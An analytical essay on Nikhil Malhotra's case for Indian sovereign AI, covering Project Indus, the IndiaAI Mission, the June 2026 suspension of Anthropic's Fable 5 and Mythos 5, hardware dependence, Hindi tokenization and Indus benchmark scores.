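# Nikhil Malhotra's case for sovereign AI and Indian foundation models

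## Nikhil Malhotra, Project Indus and the IndiaAI Mission

Nikhil Malhotra is the chief AI and innovation officer of Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company with about 149,000 staff. He leads Project Indus, a family of language models for Hindi and its dialects. He argues for sovereign AI, meaning AI over which a country has some form of control, whether of the data, the model, the hardware or the terms of access. He thinks India should produce AI, not only consume it. He has made this case piecemeal, in interviews, company articles and the documentation of his own models. The Indian government has been funding similar work through its IndiaAI Mission, and Tech Mahindra is one of the developers it supports.

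According to Tech Mahindra's profile of him, *Nikhil Malhotra*, he earned a master's degree in computing in Melbourne, works on both quantum computing and AI, and has long wanted machines to speak India's local dialects. Project Indus came out of Makers Lab, the company's research unit, which he was running when the first models appeared.

Malhotra's employer, Tech Mahindra, sells the kind of sovereign AI he argues for. On an earnings call in July 2026, its chief operating officer, Atul Soneja, told investors that the company was investing in "domain-specific and sovereign AI" and listed sovereign AI among the areas where AI is creating new demand (Tech Mahindra, 2026). The company also has a platform for sovereign language models, TeNo, and aims the Indus models at clients in banking, education and healthcare, according to Dhupar's post on the blog of the chipmaker NVIDIA, *India Enterprises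 Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*. These commercial interests don't make Malhotra's arguments wrong, but many of the figures about Indus come from Tech Mahindra itself, or from Intel and NVIDIA, which supply it and have their own reasons to advertise the project.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Its parameters are the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A small language model has roughly ten billion parameters or fewer and runs on modest hardware. Frontier models, at the other end of the range, are the most capable general models available at a given time.

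Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers measure a model's size in parameters and the amount of its training text in tokens.

Training from scratch starts from random parameter values rather than someone else's model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which costs far less but leaves the developer relying on whoever made the original. The original is often an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. People in the Indian debate use "indigenous" and "sovereign" for both kinds of model, so it helps to ask which kind they mean.

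### How Project Indus began

In June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, spoke at an *Economic Times* event in India. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former Google executive, asked him whether India could build a tool like ChatGPT. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", then added that "it's your job to like try anyway", and said he believed both things (Dixit, 2023, *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*).

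CP Gurnani, then chief executive of Tech Mahindra, shared only the first half of Altman's answer on Twitter and wrote "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman protested that the clip was out of context. As quoted by Business Today (2023), he said the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, "which I really do think is not going to work", and that it was the wrong question anyway. *'Taken out of context'* (Dixit, 2023) reports that Gurnani replied, "Thank you for clarifying. Point taken."

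So Altman's claim was narrower than the version that spread in India. He doubted that a small team with a small budget could match OpenAI at training foundation models, but he did not say that Indians could not build a language model at all. He held to his claim when he returned in February 2025. Storyboard18 quotes him telling the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that the earlier remark belonged to "a very specific time", but that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive. Project Indus doesn't really test this claim, since a small Hindi model is not an attempt to match OpenAI.

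The exchange did lead to the project, though. Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that work had started in June 2023, after a conversation with Gurnani on his return from the United States about how to "start the language revolution". Malhotra was already working on BHAML, a system that let children write computer code in a language of their choice, and Gurnani's company put him in charge of the new effort. He complained that India had translation systems but no foundation model of its own. Most Indian models of the time, he said, were built on Meta's open-weight Llama models or other existing models, whereas Indus and one rival, BharatGPT, were built from scratch.

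### The models in order

- **Early 2024.** Tech Mahindra had a version with 539 million parameters in beta testing among its own staff. Tech Mahindra's *The Indus Project* gives its training data as 10 billion tokens of Hindi and dialect text and promises an open-source release that February. Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine that his team had 14 members and that training took 48 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at least four to five days.
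- **June 2024.** On the 28th Tech Mahindra (2024) officially launched Project Indus, for Hindi and more than 37 dialects, together with a "GenAI in a box" offer with the hardware companies Dell and Intel. This model had 1.2 billion parameters. The team trained it from scratch on 22 billion tokens, according to Intel (2024), and deliberately kept it small so that small businesses and individuals could run it, according to Intel (2025).
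- **October 2024.** Indus 2.0 followed. For this one Tech Mahindra took a Hindi model with 4 billion parameters that NVIDIA had made, and added its own fine-tuning data, as Dhupar describes.
- **February 2026.** Tech Mahindra announced an education model with 8 billion parameters, Hindi-first and meant for teaching physics and other school subjects. NVIDIA supplied software and infrastructure support, and the team used an NVIDIA tool to generate half a billion tokens of synthetic text for languages where real text was scarce.
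- **Later in 2026.** Malhotra and two colleagues published Tech Mahindra's *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, an account of fine-tuning and testing NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as a possible base for future tutoring systems.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion at late-2025 exchange rates). The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a government summary, divides the programme into seven pillars: computing power, foundation models, applications, a dataset platform called AIKosh, skills, start-up finance, and safe and trusted AI. IndiaAI, a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs all seven.

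The computing pillar is more like a subsidised marketplace than a national supercomputer. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply through a portal for time on GPUs from government-approved private providers. The average price is ₹65 (about 75 US cents) per GPU hour, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025) put the going rate elsewhere at $2.50 to $3.

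Some of the people interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) were lukewarm about the Mission's subsidised GPU time. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, said that the subsidy typically covers 40 to 60 per cent of the cost and that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning runs risky. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs are better suited to running models than to training frontier ones. He also pointed out that nearly half of the Mission's budget goes to computing and only a small part to datasets, which is an awkward split for a programme about languages with little digitised text.

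The original target was 10,000 GPUs. The latest exact count is 38,231, which Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, gave to the lower house of Parliament in March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and ordered another AI system of 1.1 exaflops (about a billion billion operations per second).

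Developers of foundation models go through a separate competition. IndiaAI received 506 proposals across three phases of its call. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* explains that expert committees judge them on innovation, technical feasibility and fit with India's languages and industries. The first four winners, in spring 2025, were Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Vaishnaw added eight more in September. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists Tech Mahindra among these eight, along with the analytics company Fractal and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. The official list of twelve gives Tech Mahindra's entry as "Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab", Malhotra's old unit. By July 2026, 20 proposals had been identified for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones.

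Winners get subsidised GPU time and money for related research expenses, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) puts Tech Mahindra's approved support at ₹1.06 crore, around $120,000, and BharatGen's at ₹988.6 crore, more than 900 times as much. Tech Mahindra has quarterly revenue of $1.66 billion, so its selection is worth more as a credential than as funding.

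Official statements are vaguer about what developers owe in return. Applicants commit to milestones in their proposals, and users of the shared GPUs pay their share of the cost. In its statement on the November 2026 releases, the ministry said that models "can be made accessible" to researchers and the public through platforms such as AIKosh, wording that allows developers to publish the weights but does not require it.

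### Eight billion parameters or a trillion

In October 2025, Open Source For You's *Tech Mahindra Builds 1-Trillion-Parameter Sovereign LLM* reported that the company was developing a model of that size under the Mission. The model would be more than a hundred times larger than the education model. The source was Mohit Joshi, Gurnani's successor as chief executive, who said on the 14 October earnings call that the company was "partnering to develop" a sovereign model with a trillion parameters (Tech Mahindra, 2025, earnings call transcript). He didn't name the partner.

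The approvals look different. The government's list of the twelve winners gives no model sizes, but Entrepreneur India reports 8 billion parameters for Tech Mahindra and up to a trillion for BharatGen. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* gives the same two figures. Tech Mahindra's page about its role in the Mission describes only the 8-billion-parameter model and calls that size "a deliberate design decision". Joshi may have had some part in BharatGen's project in mind, but this is a guess, since he did not mention BharatGen when he made the remark. Neither he nor Soneja brought up a trillion-parameter model in their prepared remarks on the July 2026 call. Tech Mahindra probably won approval for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the trillion-parameter figure belongs to another winner's grant.

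Tech Mahindra announced its education model in February 2026 and planned to show it that month at the ministry's booth at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament about models from Sarvam (30 billion and 105 billion parameters), Gnani, BharatGen and the video company Avataar, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). His list did not include Tech Mahindra, but he was giving notable examples, not a full list.

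On 4 November, IANS reported two more releases, Soket's EKA-1, which covers English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages, and ZenteiQ's Dhīr, which has 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter versions that can run offline on a phone. ProKerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that the ministry launched Chariot-1 later that month, consisting of a language model and a speech model that their developer trained from scratch in India. The Mission has therefore produced working models from several teams. Malhotra's project is one of the smaller ones, and the field now includes models more than ten times its size.

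### Malhotra's case in brief

He gives three reasons why India should build such models. The first is control, because a country that only consumes AI depends on whoever supplies it. The second is language and culture. In Tech Mahindra's February 2026 announcement, he said that global foundation models are often not designed for countries as linguistically and culturally diverse as India. The third is cost, because a small model is cheap enough to build and run that India can have its own without matching American laboratories' spending.

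## Control of data, models and hardware, and dependence on US companies

In February 2026 Malhotra told the Indian technology magazine Digit that a country is self-reliant in AI if it has its own infrastructure and can control the algorithms. This test is loose, and the result depends heavily on what "own" and "control" mean. He also wants India to move from consuming AI to producing it.

In a 2025 interview, Analytics Insight's *Building Sovereign Systems, Responsible AI Teams, & Leading IndiaAI's Next Wave*, Malhotra said that sovereign AI was gaining momentum across Asia as a way to counter risks such as data theft. He counted India's data protection law, the DPDP Act, among the country's strong foundations, and told companies to watch how they create, store and move data. He said a sovereign model could be built from the ground up or customised from a global model for local use, and did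 not rank the two approaches. This was a softer position than in early 2024, when he distinguished Indus from Indian models built on Llama. Indus 2.0, which was built on an NVIDIA model, came out between the two statements.

### Five things "sovereign" can mean

People in this debate use "sovereign" to describe at least five kinds of control, and a country can have some of them without the others.

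- Data stays in the country. Companies store and process their documents and customer records on Indian soil, whoever made the model.
- The model runs on domestic machines. An Indian company or public body operates the computers, so no foreign firm can switch them off.
- An Indian organisation owns the weights, the file of parameters that makes up a finished model. It decides who may use, change or copy them.
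- An Indian team trained the model from scratch, so it chose the training text and knows what went in.
- The chips and the software that runs them come from suppliers that no foreign government can cut off.

Malhotra's test clearly requires domestic machines. It also requires having a copy of the weights, because nobody can control a model that they only reach over the internet. A licensed copy of somebody else's open-weight model would meet this requirement, since its user can modify it and keep running it. With both the machines and the weights, keeping data in the country is mostly a matter of choice. The test probably doesn't require training from scratch, since Malhotra accepts customised global models.

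Malhotra presumably uses "own infrastructure" to mean machines that Indians own, so a data centre full of NVIDIA chips would count. No Indian model, including his, would meet a stricter definition that required machines India could make or replace without American help.

Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs the BharatGen consortium, said in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that some dependencies are unavoidable but that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values that developers instil in the last stages of training. A team that fine-tunes a foreign model has some control over the values but very little over the other three.

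### The argument in steps

Malhotra has not set out his reasoning step by step. Combined with what others on his side add, it goes roughly like this:

1. Reliance on American models exposes India to sudden withdrawal, to foreign law and to loss of data.
2. Indian models remove that exposure.
3. So India should build them.

The first premise holds up well on withdrawal but less well on data. The second premise is weaker, because much of the protection comes from holding a model's weights, whoever trained it, and because Indian models also depend on the US.

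### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not enforce the order selectively, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

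The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, but thought the problem was minor. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic settled the dispute by promising to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release, and that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations, according to Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*.

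India had more at stake than most countries. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that India is Anthropic's second-largest market, though Lakshmi T puts its share of the customer base at only 5.8 per cent in 2025. Evidence of damage is thin. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper Hindu BusinessLine, said on 13 June that there was no direct impact yet, but that was a Saturday and the models had been off for less than a day. Open Source For You's *Indian Startups Reassess Foreign AI Dependence After Fable 5* describes founders' fears that another cut-off could suddenly disrupt businesses built on foreign models, more than losses from this one.

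Customers could also switch providers. Lakshmi T reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the shutdown, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Malhotra has made no known public comment on the episode, although it is the best real case his argument has. Other Indian technologists had plenty to say, and Bhushan (2026), in *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI*, collected their reactions:

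- T. V. Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, asked the government to set aside ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) for AI and other advanced technology. That is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.
- Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. He did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars chasing the frontier.
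- Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, wanted Indian models at the frontier, so that India's cyber defenders would never depend on tools that a foreign order could remove.

Three people proposed different policies in response to the same event. Only Tandon's clearly requires India to train its own frontier models, while Vembu's could begin with downloading an existing model.

The government responded both domestically and diplomatically. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing the Economic Times, that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The recommendations could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. The government also wanted more data centres in India so that processing stays in the country.

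India raised the matter in Washington, where it was attending a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, told reporters there that if India is to use the technology "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" (Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*). He said he had received an assurance from American officials, who had indicated that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

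This has some value, but probably not much, because it is an Indian official's account of a conversation. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary handling the talks, spoke more cautiously of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models. American policy on India has also shifted repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a group of countries that needed licences for advanced AI chips, and the rule was gone by May (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India then joined Pax Silica during the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, on the promise that trusted partners would get access to the full range of AI technology, but the order to Anthropic came four months later.

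The assurance also covers only technology that India already has, so it does not stop a supplier from refusing to sell something new. In April 2026, before any export order, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications were pressing Anthropic for early access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had limited the release because it considered the model too dangerous to offer widely. By August, Lakshmi T writes, a handful of Indian government agencies and companies had access to a preview version.

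### Data location and foreign law

Data theft is the only risk Malhotra named in the 2025 interview, and it is the weakest reason for building a model. Indian law does not treat data leaving the country as a loss in itself. The DPDP Act lets companies send personal data abroad, except where the government restricts transfers to particular countries. Some sectors have tighter rules. The Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store payment data only in India, and some banking and identity records have their own storage rules.

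Foreign companies can meet rules like these. Anthropic now serves Indian customers through Amazon's cloud region in India, as Lakshmi T explains, so a bank in Mumbai can use Claude without its text leaving the country. But Amazon operates the machines and Anthropic controls the weights, so another order like the one in June could switch that service off just as easily. In Bhushan's article, Manoj Dhanda, founder of the Indian cloud company Utho, likewise distinguishes owning data from owning capability.

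Local storage doesn't fully protect data from foreign law either. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. In The Innovator's *Sovereignty In The Age Of AI*, Andy Wyckoff of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, names the act as one of the unsettled problems for countries that try to protect data by agreement. Suppliers also have their own reasons to keep data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

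A company that runs a model on its own machines avoids both problems. Malhotra gave an example from Saudi Arabia, where Tech Mahindra used small language models in a search tool partly to protect the client's privacy. But the benefit comes from where the model runs and who operates it, so a model from France or China would offer the same protection. Running the model in-house also doesn't stop ordinary theft, since a thief can break into a server in Pune as well as one in Virginia.

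### Downloaded models

Open-weight models are the main problem with arguing that India should build its own models because American ones are risky. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers sent requests to a model that Anthropic ran itself. Once a company has downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can't turn that copy off. The US government could stop the next version from being published, but the copy in India would keep working.

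Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science and founder of ZenteiQ, told Shaastra that developers release open models because doing so helps their own businesses, and that they may stop once they have gathered enough data and feedback. His company builds models, so he has a stake in this, but the worry is reasonable. If releases stopped, Indian users would keep the models they had, but these would fall further behind each month. That is a slower and milder problem than losing access overnight, and it would give the country time to respond.

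People who know how to train a model do help at that point. For control, this seems the best reason to train some models from scratch even while good ones are free to download. The resulting model may be unremarkable, but the team can make another. A developer that trains from scratch also knows what text the model was trained on, which matters if the worry is hidden bias or tampering. Using Chinese open models, as Vembu suggests, protects Indian companies against an American order, but they would have to trust training that nobody in India saw.

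An Indian model protects its users only if it can do the work they were using the foreign one for. An 8-billion-parameter Hindi tutor can't replace Fable 5 in software engineering, and Indus would not have helped a company that used Fable for that in June. Bhushan's article recommends that companies treat models as interchangeable, run open-weight models themselves where those are good enough, and use closed models where they are better, without letting anything essential depend on one they can't control.

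### NVIDIA and the hardware beneath Indus

Project Indus has gradually moved towards an American supplier. Its first models, which were small and trained from scratch, come closest to full sovereignty, since Tech Mahindra owned the weights and an Indian business could run them on its own machines. But an American company almost certainly designed the GPUs used to train them, because India has no comparable chip.

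From Indus 2.0 onwards, the project also relied on NVIDIA for models and software. In the 2025 interview, after Indus 2.0 had come out, Malhotra still called Project Indus "our sovereign LLM for India". It meets his own test for sovereignty, because Tech Mahindra has the weights and can run them in India, but Indus 2.0 falls short of Ramakrishnan's standard.

India would feel the loss of a chip supplier more slowly than the loss of a model supplier. If the US banned chip sales to India, the GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running, but India would lose access to replacements, newer generations and, in time, software support. The US licensing rule of January 2025 shows that such a ban is a real possibility, even though the rule did not last.

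India as a whole also depends on US companies. Its digital services run largely on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to a Brookings report that The Innovator summarises, and its AI developers and the IndiaAI Mission use large numbers of NVIDIA GPUs. In August 2026 the engineering group Larsen & Toubro won an order to build what it called India's largest single-cluster AI facility, with 10,000 NVIDIA B300 chips, Lakshmi T reports.

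Brookings credits India with spreading its dependence across suppliers, and names chips from four American companies, Google, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova, as alternatives under consideration. Having several suppliers helps if one raises its prices or runs short, but a single US export order could stop them all. A 7-nanometre processor from India's own Shakti project, led by IIT Madras, is expected to be ready by 2028, but it is unclear whether it could replace American chips for training large models.

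Tech Mahindra is also a foreign supplier in some countries. Malhotra cites its work on Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesia's national language, as an example of a localised solution, but for Indonesia this kind of sovereign AI involves relying on an Indian company.

### Digital colony or managed interdependence

Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, makes the control argument more forcefully than Malhotra does. In November 2026 he compared India's position with colonial trade, when the country exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, and must avoid becoming a digital colony (Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026)). He had already warned of "technological colonisation" before the June cut-off, and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns*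 (2026) took the cut-off as support for his view. He proposes investing in domestic models, computing power and talent.

Raghavan's company, Sarvam, sells the remedy he proposes, as Malhotra's does. Sarvam raised $300 million within days of the cut-off, half of it from the IT company HCLTech, but Outlook Business shows that the talks were already well advanced.

The comparison with cotton is right that foreign companies earn the profits from the finished product and India pays for it. But it is misleading because cotton that has gone to Manchester is no longer in India, whereas Indian developers can still train on text that an American company has used. Their main shortages are money and chips. An Indian buyer also doesn't make the trade fair for the people who supply the data, since a company in Bengaluru could just as easily keep the profits. Manu Chopra, whose company Karya pays people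 to record India's smaller languages, told Shaastra that he wants to avoid a system in which communities contribute data "and someone else makes all the money".

Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and former Israeli innovation attaché in India, defines sovereignty in AI as running the whole chain of technology without depending on anyone. She concludes that "we have yet to see a nation that is fully sovereign in AI" (Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026)). Even the largest countries and companies run into limits of land, energy and money, so in practice governments manage their dependencies. She expects them to form blocs in which each member supplies a different part.

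Sherman is right under her own definition, but this barely weakens Malhotra's case because his standard is less demanding. No one meets her standard, while almost anyone with a server and a downloaded model could meet his. Neither standard gives a government much help in deciding which dependencies to accept.

People who favour managed interdependence try to answer that question by proposing that a country keep control where it is strong, accept dependence where it is weak, and have enough partners and reserves to cope if one partner pulls out. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, calls full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow, and for most countries impossible. According to The Innovator's summary of the institute's report, India controls its data rules and digital public services, steers investment in computing and models, and depends on others for chips, energy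 and frontier-scale computing. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, argued for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States a month before the cut-off.

But India was already a trusted partner in June, and the order applied to its citizens anyway. Defenders can answer that membership of Pax Silica at least got Krishnan a meeting with American officials within two weeks. The Blair Institute's idea of sovereignty also includes keeping a fallback in case outside access fails, a point on which it agrees with Malhotra. A country that depends on foreign models for most things still needs some models it can run itself, and people who can maintain them.

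BharatGen has joined Project Tapestry, in which participants from seven countries plan to build frontier models that none of them could build alone. Each partner keeps its own data and computing power and can train its own version of the shared model. If the project works, India would have a large model that no single government could withdraw, though the partners would still depend on chip suppliers to train it.

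## Whether foreign models fail India's languages and cultures

Malhotra argues that global models handle Hindi's dialects badly and so leave out people who don't speak English. He also argues that a model carries the cultural biases of the country that made it.

In Intel's case study of Project Indus, Malhotra said that global technology companies "do a good job with the basic languages but don't cover the dialects", and that only 20 per cent of people in India's smaller cities speak English. He also said that every country has its own cultural biases and "doesn't want another country's biases projected into their AI conversations". In an earlier interview with Analytics India Magazine, he complained that GPT-4 and Llama under-represent Indian languages, and said he wanted to serve languages with as few as 100,000 to 200,000 speakers.

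Jain and Thakur, who work in the office of India's principal scientific adviser, also argued in a 2026 white paper that relying only on foreign models risks under-representing Indian languages. They added that any bias in a foundation model can spread to every application that depends on it.

### Why Hindi is harder than English for a language model

A model learns a language from text, and the web has very little Hindi for the number of people who speak it. Hindi makes up about 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, according to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). The dialects have far less. Hindi has 0.26 per cent of Wikipedia's articles, Maithili 0.022 per cent, Bhojpuri 0.014 per cent and Awadhi 0.004 per cent. A large cleaned collection of web text has 14 million words of Maithili,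 about one per speaker, and 600,000 words of Dogri, about one for every five speakers, according to *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

Developers also need people who can tell whether a model's output is right. Malhotra told Intel that his team struggled to find anyone who knew both a local dialect and the Hindi his team spoke. Researchers also work with very few people. Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) used two translators and one expert per dialect to build *INDIC-DIALECT*, a test of 11 dialects.

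A model's tokenizer also determines how many tokens a Hindi word takes. The greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) has six characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number: four consonants, a vowel sign and a mark that silences a vowel. Computers usually store each of these as three bytes, so the word takes 18 bytes, while "hello" takes five. Most tokenizers start from bytes and merge sequences that occur often in their training text into single entries. A tokenizer with no merged entries for Hindi needs 18 tokens for नमस्ते. One that has entries for the characters but not for longer sequences needs six, and one built for Hindi may need only one.

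Lack of Hindi text is only part of the cause. Many tokenizers first cut text into unbroken runs of letters, but Unicode classes Devanagari's vowel signs as marks, not letters. This rule cuts नमस्ते into four pieces, and no later step can rejoin them. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. The faulty version used 3.36 tokens per Hindi word and the corrected one 1.32, while English became only 1.6 per cent less efficient. Raising the share of Nepali, which also uses Devanagari, from 5 to 95 per cent of the training text changed the faulty version's token count by less than 2 per cent. The researchers found the rule in 63 per cent of the most-downloaded text-generation models they could classify.

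OpenAI had already corrected it in GPT-4o, and the improvement is large. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran the same 2,009 sentences through several tokenizers in English and in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. These are the tokens needed for each English token:

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Maithili | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 4.88 | 4.69 |
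| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 3.12 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.57 |

Extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use, and reduce how much text it can process at once. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-support bot on GPT-4o that costs 56,640 rupees a month in English would cost 89,145 rupees in Hindi. The tokenizer was therefore a good reason to want a Hindi model when Project Indus began in 2023. It is a much weaker reason now, at least when the alternative is OpenAI, which kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5. But DeepSeek's V4 models still split Hindi the same way V3 did.

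Developers can also change a model's tokenizer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a replacement that cut an existing model's tokens per Hindi word from 2.05 to 1.66. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that BharatGen designed a tokenizer that needs 1.43 tokens per Hindi word, against 2.65 for Llama's, but trained its Param-1 model with an NVIDIA tokenizer.

### How Makers Lab built the 1.2-billion-parameter model

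Malhotra sent teams to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and parts of Bihar to collect Hindi and dialect text. He told Intel that village elders were hard to convince because they worried about giving away their language. The teams brought back old books and digitised them. Members of the public submitted another 150,000 samples online, and Tech Mahindra asked its own staff for everyday sentences.

This was the distinctive part of the project, but it probably supplied little of the training data. Even at 50 tokens each, the online samples would total 7.5 million tokens, less than 0.05 per cent of the 22 billion used to train the model. The old books would add to that, but Makers Lab gives no figure for them in the model's documentation. The documentation lists Malhotra first among the model's four developers.

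Much of the rest came from Hindi news sites, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. The team also machine-translated part of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, into Hindi. In an article on the earlier 539-million-parameter version, Analytics India Magazine reported that field collection alone would have taken years and that translation added significantly to the amount of text.

Cleaning, which included a filter for biased language, reduced more than 500 gigabytes of raw text to about 200. For the earlier version, people labelled 70,000 to 80,000 sentences to train a tool that recognises nine kinds of bias. The team then built a tokenizer with 32,300 entries for Hindi and its dialects. If the 22 billion tokens cover all the cleaned text, each token represents about nine bytes, or three Devanagari characters. GPT-4's tokenizer averages about one character per token, so the tokenizer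 design seems to have worked.

The dialect coverage is less clear. Makers Lab describes the model as covering Hindi and 37 dialects, but the model's language tags list only Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri. The documentation names four dialects in which the team collected text: Maithili, Bhojpuri, Magahi and Braj Bhasha. Developers often fill in tags carelessly, so the short list doesn't prove that the other dialects are missing. But Makers Lab gives no test score for any dialect. Counting Maithili and Dogri as Hindi dialects is also questionable, since India's constitution recognises both as separate languages.

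### The model's test scores

Makers Lab did publish scores on several standard multiple-choice tests. The last column gives the score that random guessing would earn.

| Test | Language | Indus (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | English | 23.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | English | 25.0 | 25 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | English | 49.6 | 50 |
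| ARC-Easy (school science) | Hindi | about 36 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | Hindi | 22 to 25 | 25 |

The model does no better than guessing on English tests, but those scores are almost no help in judging its Hindi. Malhotra's team gave it a tokenizer for Hindi and trained it on Hindi text, so English is the wrong language to test it in.

The Hindi scores are more useful. Indus scores about 11 standard errors above chance on ARC-Easy, so it certainly learned something. But it does no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, which consists of questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong. The model probably learned which Hindi words go together and little beyond that, so I wouldn't credit it with reasoning.

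Malhotra described the results more favourably. He told Intel that Indus "delivered competitive performance for Indic Eval", the suite that includes the Hindi tests, despite having far fewer parameters than the models his team compared it with, which he didn't name. "Competitive" could be fair, because other small models also do badly in Indian languages. But he also said Indus had performed well on the ARC challenge and HellaSwag. Unless he had other results in mind, that is wrong, because the published scores on both are at chance. Makers Lab also cites the scores as evidence of competitive text generation, which none of these tests measures, and Tech Mahindra advertises "top benchmarking results".

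Malhotra's colleague Prabhjinder Bedi, an executive in Tech Mahindra's business process services arm, made a bigger claim in the company's *Linguistic and Digital Equity Through AI*. Bedi wrote that its Indus model achieves 92 per cent accuracy in Hindi, against a "global benchmark" of 70 per cent, but doesn't name the test, the version of Indus or the models behind the 70 per cent, and gives no method. Without those details, the 92 per cent figure can't be used as evidence.

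### Foreign models in standard Hindi

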